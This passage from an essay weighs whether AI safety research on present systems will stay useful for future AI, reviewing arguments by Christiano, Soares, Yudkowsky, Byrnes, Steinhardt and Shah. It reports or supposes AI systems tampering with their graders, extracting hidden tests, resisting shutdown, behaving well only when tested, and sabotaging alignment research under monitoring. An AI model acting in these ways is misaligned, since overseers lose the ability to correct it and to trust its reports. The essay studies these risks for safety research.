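| A clear boundary between agent and environment | Safety work relies on it strongly, and it is moderately likely to last | Partly fails. An agent can sometimes reach the software that scores it. |

Most of the assumptions have held at least partly. Gauthier expected most of them to become obsolete within decades, but only eight years have passed, so the prediction could still be right.

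The most surprising assumption to survive is that an agent has a finite set of actions. Krakovna and Leike had good reasons to doubt it, since a robot can move its arm by any amount, but it survived because the field moved from robots to text. It now means much less than it did for an Atari agent. Each token comes from a fixed list, but a sequence of tokens can be a program, so a test can't cover everything the agent might do.

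The boundary between agent and environment has proved less reliable. RL theory treats the reward as coming from outside the agent. Amodei and colleagues objected in 2016 that some physical device has to compute the reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to extract information about hidden tests show how weak the boundary can be when the agent and its test are both software.

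Arguably the most important change since 2018 is that, with pretraining, agents no longer start out knowing almost nothing. The gridworlds, the Atari experiments and much of the work on side effects relied on the assumption that they would, but it wasn't on the list. Pretraining made it outdated without replacing neural networks, gradient descent or RL. So the assumptions on a list can each hold up well while the list still misses the change that most affects which safety research stays useful.

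### How much the record can prove

Preference learning, reward hacking and interpretability are famous today because they carried over to later systems, so their success is little evidence of a new research project's chances. The less successful examples were not chosen at random either, since they were prominent enough to be remembered. A proper count would include hundreds of forgotten papers.

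A list that researchers wrote before they knew the outcome is a fairer sample. Besides scalable oversight, reward hacking and side effects, Amodei and colleagues named safe exploration and robustness to situations unlike those in training. All five are still recognisable problems. Safe exploration may have changed most, because language models do most of their trial and error in software rather than in physical settings such as offices. But almost any learning system could have these five problems, so their survival is weaker evidence than it first appears. The paper's specific remedies, which are a harder test, have done worse.

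Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) drew up a new list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, partly in response to large-scale models. Its four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both lists, evidently thought the first needed revising, although much of its content fits under the new headings.

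Descriptions of problems understandably lasted longer than solutions. Reward hacking needs only an imperfect reward and a system that optimises it, whereas a side-effect penalty also needs a workable description of the world and a safe way to do nothing. The main solution that lasted was preference learning, which needed only examples people could compare and a network that could learn from the comparisons. Both were easier to get with language models than with robots.

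The record is also hard to interpret because some of the same people worked on both earlier and later systems. Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT, and Olah moved from image networks to language models. They may have carried over their skills and interests as much as their findings. If so, the early research was useful as training for researchers, and work on a different kind of system might have trained them equally well. No one can know whether InstructGPT would have come later, or at all, without the Atari experiments.

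## Whether safety research should build on present systems

Safety researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows what advanced AI systems will look like. Christiano made the best-known case for starting with present methods in the 2016 essay that introduced the term prosaic AGI. He argued that this kind of AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Developers could already write code that might, with enough compute, train a powerful agent to maximise something easy to measure, such as a company's profit, but nobody knew how to train it to do what the company's shareholders really wanted.

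### Christiano's case from 2016

Christiano thought the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, because he knew of no convincing argument against it and because learning algorithms with a lot of compute had done surprisingly well for 30 years. Others gave similar or higher figures in 2019 interviews summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. Rohin Shah put the chance that AGI would use "essentially current techniques" at 30–40%. Adam Gleave gave only 10–20% for small variations on current techniques, but 40–50% for an AGI that researchers of the time could understand fairly easily from a PhD thesis about it. The estimates therefore depend heavily on what counts as present methods. Gleave also said he would raise his estimate if more compute and data led to further milestones, and they have done so many times since.

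Christiano's second argument was about timing. He guessed that, because of diminishing returns, an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years. For example, if the value of research grows with the logarithm of the total hours, T, an extra hour adds about 1/T. It's then worth ten times as much if researchers put in a tenth as many hours before AI arrives.

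This matters because an early AGI is more likely to be prosaic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI within 15 years is 30%, and that it would be prosaic in 60% of early cases and 15% of late ones. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 28.5%. If work counts ten times as much in the early cases, prosaic AGI accounts for

(10 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) / (10 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 51%

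of what is at stake for a researcher choosing a project today.

The factor of ten is the weakest part of this argument. Christiano presented it as a simple heuristic, and it may be too high if AI systems do most safety research. They could then put a huge number of hours into the problem shortly before advanced AI arrives, even if it arrives early, so an hour of human work today would count for less.

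He also expected that techniques shared by prosaic AGI and other kinds of AGI would cause the same safety problems in both. Since 2016, problems such as reward hacking have carried over to newer systems better than specific solutions have.

Finally, he replies to people who would rather wait. Suppose the right approach to safety depends entirely on a detail that nobody knows yet, such as the architecture, and that the most likely option has probability p. If researchers work on that option now, there's a chance p that their work will apply. If they knew the detail, all of their work would apply, so knowing it would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p, or fourfold for p = 0.25. The speedup is smaller if work on one option helps with the others. If half its value carries over, the expected useful share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and knowing the detail speeds them up only 1.6-fold.

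The bound is much less reassuring when p is small. If the most likely design anyone can describe has a 2% chance of being right, knowing the right design could speed up the work 50-fold. The bound also leaves out the benefit of having the system to experiment on, which Christiano thought might make researchers several times more efficient.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, the economist Robin Hanson thought that about a hundred people should pay attention to AI safety, but that most effort would be wasted until the problem became clear or researchers had a concrete design to work with. As of 2026, researchers have concrete designs that misbehave in ways they can study. Hanson's argument therefore now supports working on present systems, provided that advanced AI will resemble them.

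### Gauthier's paradigm gap

Gauthier objected in 2018 that advanced AI might not resemble the systems of the time. He compared safety researchers to city planners in the 1890s, when New York had over 100,000 horses. Their manure and carcasses were a serious threat to public health, and planners looked for better ways to remove them. The problem disappeared when cars replaced horses, but cars brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which Gauthier thought nobody could have prepared for in the age of horses.

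Gauthier argued that safety researchers may be working on problems that won't exist, as planners once did with horse manure, or on solutions that will become useless even if the problem remains. For example, horses also ran people over, but he said the measures against it looked nothing like airbags and stop lights. He therefore wanted researchers to discount the value of present safety work by the chance of a paradigm shift, and to look for questions and solutions that don't depend on any one assumption about the technology.

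Krakovna and Leike replied that people in the age of horses could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, which would have been useful for cars. Leike suggested that imagining extremely fast horses might have led someone to propose roads without pedestrians. Some worries, such as the effect of high speed on the human body, would have proved baseless, but they thought preparing early was still worthwhile.

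The history of stop lights supports this argument. In 1868, London installed a gas-lit signal outside Parliament to control horse-drawn traffic. It exploded within weeks, but the idea of making traffic take turns worked just as well for cars.

Gauthier is right that an expected benefit has to include the chance that the work becomes irrelevant. But his analogy suggests too large a discount for most of the changes that researchers expect. Krakovna and Leike thought that a shift as big as the one from horses to cars would mean deep learning or reinforcement learning becoming obsolete. Replacing attention would be a much smaller change.

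### The sharp left turn

Safety findings could also stop holding even if the methods don't change. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that an AI system will begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to the new situations but its alignment won't.

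His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and as a result humans evolved hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept the same desires and invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares argues that training affects abilities and goals differently. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because the same logic and facts apply everywhere. For example, a system with false beliefs about physics will make plans that fail. But accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so nothing similar pushes a system towards the goals its developers intended. Almost any goal also gives it a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against training that taught it to accept shutdown.

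Soares imagines a company that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let operators remove them from a game and give good answers to moral dilemmas, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, what the systems learned about avoiding errors in reasoning still works, but what they learned about accepting shutdown does not. Such a turn doesn't require a system that rewrites itself, since humans outperformed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. In a follow-up essay, he argues that most current research proposals neglect this problem.

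If he is right, good test results on present models are almost worthless as evidence about later ones. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a probability of 30% and then sees a model pass its safety tests. If the model was 90% likely to pass whether or not a sharp left turn lies ahead, the probability stays at 30%. If it was only 60% likely to pass in the case where one does, the probability falls to

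(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

The dispute is largely about whether there would be any early signs. Soares said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would hardly count as evidence either way. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say which levels. His prediction is therefore very hard to test, and he admits that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late.

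The evolution analogy is suggestive but limited, because natural selection couldn't inspect people's brains or retrain those who started using contraception. Developers can do both with a model, at least until it can stop them, and Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. His argument that reality corrects beliefs but not goals is stronger. Developers can use training to correct a model's behaviour only if they can tell good behaviour from bad, which gets harder as models become more capable than their supervisors.

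### Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano

In 2018, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related criticism of Christiano's research. Christiano hoped to build aligned AI in stages, with modestly capable systems helping people train slightly more capable ones.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano reasoned as if training a system to do X produced a system that does X. He expected gradient descent to produce a system that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles", meaning ordinary-looking inputs that lead to wrong outputs. Adversarial examples, such as pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier mistake one object for another, show that networks have such flaws. The problem is worse in a powerful system, because it searches through unusual plans and may come across the flaws itself. Yudkowsky also thought the first stage would already be dangerous, since a system has to be very intelligent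 to help align an even more intelligent one.

Finally, he argued that accepting correction is unnatural for an intelligent agent, and compared it to believing that 51 is prime. One could perhaps build a superintelligence with that belief and no other fault, but almost everything else it learned about arithmetic would conflict with it. He thought that training on human-labelled examples would be far too weak to make an agent accept correction.

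Christiano replied that developers would keep training the system on the unusual inputs it came across, so its errors would stay rare. He also said the system had to never fail catastrophically, but didn't have to match human intentions exactly, and he hoped it could stay well away from anything irreversible. He agreed that the hard case is one where even a very small failure rate would be disastrous.

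Later experiments with Go support Yudkowsky's expectation about flaws. In 2022 researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in over 97% of games, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. In 2024 a team tried three ways of making Go programs more robust, including repeated training against such attacks, but newly trained adversaries overcame all three defenses. So Christiano's remedy has failed so far in a game with exact rules. But losing at Go is not a catastrophic failure in his sense, and the experiments didn't test whether a system can avoid such failures by a wide margin.

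Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them and therefore can't choose what the systems will want. Developers can only test safety methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on a system that could. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, not simply that researchers should switch from experiments to theory.

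The book's point about the first try requires only that some failure remain invisible or harmless in weaker systems and be irreversible in a stronger one, even if the turn is not especially sharp. Such a failure is more plausible than it was in 2018, now that some models have been found to recognise when they are being tested.

### Byrnes's argument for a different kind of system

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever training or tools developers add, but that an algorithm more like the human brain will. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. He says many of them agree that methods might change, but then answer all other questions as if they won't.

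Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, people learned to farm, write software and build rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

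He draws several predictions from this:

- Training a human-level system from scratch may take only one gaming GPU, and a thousand times less compute than developers used for LLMs in 2022.
- Once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence may take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
- AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

If so, tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system, and rules for large data centres would do little to stop them. Researchers would also have hardly any time to study weak versions of it.

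Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives examples such as wheels on suitcases. He answers the objection that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning by arguing that methods can differ enormously in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute and in how hard they are to align.

The brain proves that a learner can be far more efficient than an LLM, but not that people will find the algorithm soon or that the last steps will take so little work. A small genome can contain a lot of useful structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and engineers would have to find a substitute for it. Byrnes describes his compute estimate as a guess and deliberately doesn't argue here for his claim that LLMs will fall short. He says, for example, that they will never found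 a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Benchmark results from 2026 provide little evidence about a project like that.

The new method might also be combined with present ones, which would then be part of the new system. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* suggests that the transition could be more gradual if the new method were mixed with LLMs or trained to imitate far more data than any person sees. A commenter on another copy says a new paradigm could build on LLMs even if LLMs alone aren't enough.

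Others agree with Byrnes that a new paradigm could come soon but think it would change less. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance of a comparable advance within t years is then

t / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another advance on that scale reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. If deep learning is dated to 2010, the chance of another advance that big reaches 25% after about five years. Within 15 years, the chance is 63% for an advance on the scale of the transformer and 48% for one on the scale of deep learning. These figures are very rough, because the rule behind them ignores everything specific to AI and the result depends on which past advances one counts.

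Alexander also asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and today's LLMs would be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. If so, many findings about gradient descent could still hold even after a breakthrough next year. In an earlier essay, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes wrote that 10 or 20 years is more than enough time to invent, refine and scale a new method.

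### Steinhardt's essays

In a series of essays in early 2022, Steinhardt partly agreed with the pessimists. He argued that "more is different" in AI, a phrase he borrowed from the physicist Philip Anderson. A small amount of uranium does nothing special, for example, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear reaction. One of his machine learning cases was GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had not trained it to do so. He therefore expected future systems to differ in kind from present ones, and thought researchers should use thought experiments as well as trends.

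*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* applies this idea to safety by dividing the development of advanced AI into three phases and predicting new problems in each. These come first from badly specified rewards, then from models that deceive their developers, and finally from goals that generalize badly to new situations.

But Steinhardt also argued that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, even across changes of this kind. For instance, researchers discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013 and have since found them in many other kinds of network. He also pointed to biology, where findings have carried over even though qualitative changes are common. Much of what researchers learned about genetics from peas and fruit flies, for example, also applies to people.

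The two claims are compatible because a finding is different from a trend. The finding that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool neural networks is still useful, even though the exact error rate of a 2013 classifier is not. Steinhardt stressed that researchers have to work out which version of a finding should generalise and what might stop it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a qualitative change makes earlier experiments worthless. It is a weaker answer to Soares, because researchers could check each of these findings after the change and correct any mistakes, and none of the examples involved a system that was trying to hide something.

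### Approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues deal with the same problem by assuming "approximate continuity", which means that general ability will not make large jumps as long as compute, data and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, for example if AI systems greatly increased the amount of research. Sudden improvements are consistent with the assumption if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly became good at one skill would usually still lack others needed for a complicated plan.

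This assumption lets researchers work on one generation of models at a time. If a safety finding keeps 90% of its value from each generation to the next, it keeps about 35% (0.9¹⁰) after ten generations. But researchers who repeat the work on every new generation only need findings to carry over from the previous one. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for the abilities that the next several increases in scale could plausibly bring, and leave more distant risks for later.

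They cite a historical survey of technologies by Grace and colleagues, which found that jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress were rare but did happen. Performance on benchmarks that combine many tasks is also fairly predictable. Owen's forecasts over a tenfold increase in compute were off by at most 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its compute.

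Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for cases where accuracy jumped from chance to over 90% between one model and the next, and found only a few. One was GPT-4's result on a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize. That jump involved about ten times as much compute, an unusually large increase between successive models.

They also give three reasons for caution. A new method within the current paradigm could scale much better than its predecessors. After a company finishes its safety tests, someone outside it could discover a way of using the model that suddenly makes it far more capable. And a paradigm shift would remove the basis for the assumption.

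The assumption is also hard for outsiders to check. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 need not contradict it, because the inputs may have grown quickly too. But the leading companies don't publish how much compute they used.

The assumption of continuity also covers only abilities. A model could get slightly better every month at recognising tests until it began to behave well only in tests. Its abilities would have grown smoothly while its behaviour changed abruptly. Continuity gives researchers time to react to the failures they can see. It makes it less likely that an all-powerful system will appear suddenly, but it doesn't rule out the failure that Soares and Yudkowsky worry about most.

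### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show how these disagreements affect the value of present research. For each role that present methods might play in advanced AI systems, let p be the probability of that role and s the share of a finding's value that would survive. The expected share that survives is the sum of p × s over all the possible roles. The numbers here are invented.

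| Role of present methods | Probability, p | Share that survives, s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the system | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| One part among others | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Absent | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **38%** |

To see which input matters most, one can change them one at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Expected share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Share that survives if present methods are the core | 20–90% | 22–50% |
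| Share that survives if they are one part | 10–60% | 30–50% |
| Share that survives if they are absent | 0–30% | 36–42% |
| Probability that they are the core (with the rest split 2 to 1 between the other cases) | 10–70% | 27–49% |

The answer depends most on how much safety research survives if present methods are the core of the system, and somewhat less on the forecast of whether those methods will last. This ranking comes partly from the ranges of the estimates and partly from how the total is calculated. Raising the survival share, s, by ten percentage points in one case raises the total by ten points times the probability of that case, so s matters most in the most likely case.

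Someone who agrees with Byrnes might assign the three cases probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%. With the same survival shares, the expected share of a finding's value that survives falls from 38% to about 16%, and over half of that 16% comes from the case where present methods are absent. Someone who agrees with Soares might keep the original probabilities but expect only 5% of a finding's value to survive in each case, which makes the overall figure 5%. With these numbers, the sharp left turn is a more serious objection to present research than a change of paradigm.

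The result also varies with the kind of finding. For a general finding about reward hacking, the survival shares might be 90%, 80% and 60%, which gives a total of 80%. For the location of a particular feature inside one model, they might be 30%, 5% and 0%, which gives 14%. Researchers have little influence over the probabilities, but they can choose questions whose answers are more likely to survive.

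### What follows for a research portfolio

Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour "anytime" mitigations, which developers could quickly add to the current training process if necessary. Some of these should still work if the method changes. For instance, a company can restrict which files and tools a system may use whether or not the system is a transformer. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning would not work on a system like BDH-CQ.

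Even the most robust restrictions work only if someone applies them. Shah and colleagues rely on dangerous abilities appearing first in frontier models from a few large developers. If Byrnes is right that a gaming GPU will be enough for a dangerous system, many people could build one without applying any restrictions.

Theory that doesn't depend on a particular method would be useful in more cases, but it may not be ready in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experimental project has a 50% chance of success and a theoretical one 5%, and that 38% of the experimental findings' value would survive, compared with 80% of the theory's. If success in either project would be equally valuable, the expected values are 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The theoretical project is better only if its success would be worth almost five times as much, or if less than 8% of the experimental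 findings' value survives. Someone who agrees with Soares could reasonably choose theory on these numbers, but most others would choose experiments. MIRI, which did more than almost anyone to promote such theory, announced in 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

Researchers needn't all choose the same project. If the returns in each case grow with the logarithm of the effort, and work on one case doesn't help with the others, each case's share of the effort should equal its probability. With a 20% chance that present methods will be absent, about 20% of the effort should go to research that doesn't need them. If Byrnes's figure of 95% is roughly right and people's research follows their expectations, the field devotes much less than that to such research. So even someone who thinks Byrnes is probably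 wrong could support more work on his scenario.

In 2023, Anthropic made a different argument for a portfolio. It didn't know how difficult safety would be, so it planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It also argued that researchers need access to frontier models, partly because large models differ in kind from small ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it builds and sells such models. It acknowledged that safety research of this kind could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

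In its pessimistic scenario, experiments are meant to show that safety methods don't work and to persuade the world to stop. Christiano similarly wrote in 2016 that strong evidence that prosaic AGI can't be aligned would be extremely important, because the world would then have to rely on coordination. A finding that changes what people decide to build can therefore be valuable even if it never applies to an advanced system, and the survival calculation leaves out this benefit.

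The remaining option is to let AI systems do the later research. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety, because people won't be able to keep up. They hope for what they call bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned systems helps align the next. Human researchers' findings would then need to hold only for the first systems that can take over the research, which are likely to be much closer to present models than a superintelligence would be.

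This plan makes research on present systems more valuable, but it depends heavily on the first handover. Shah and colleagues point out that restrictions and monitoring alone aren't enough for that handover. They can stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best work on aligning its successor, and sabotage would be hard to detect in research that people struggle to verify. AI may also speed up capabilities research more than safety research. For the plan to succeed, people have to align at least one generation of capable systems themselves and find reliable ways to check the research those systems produce.
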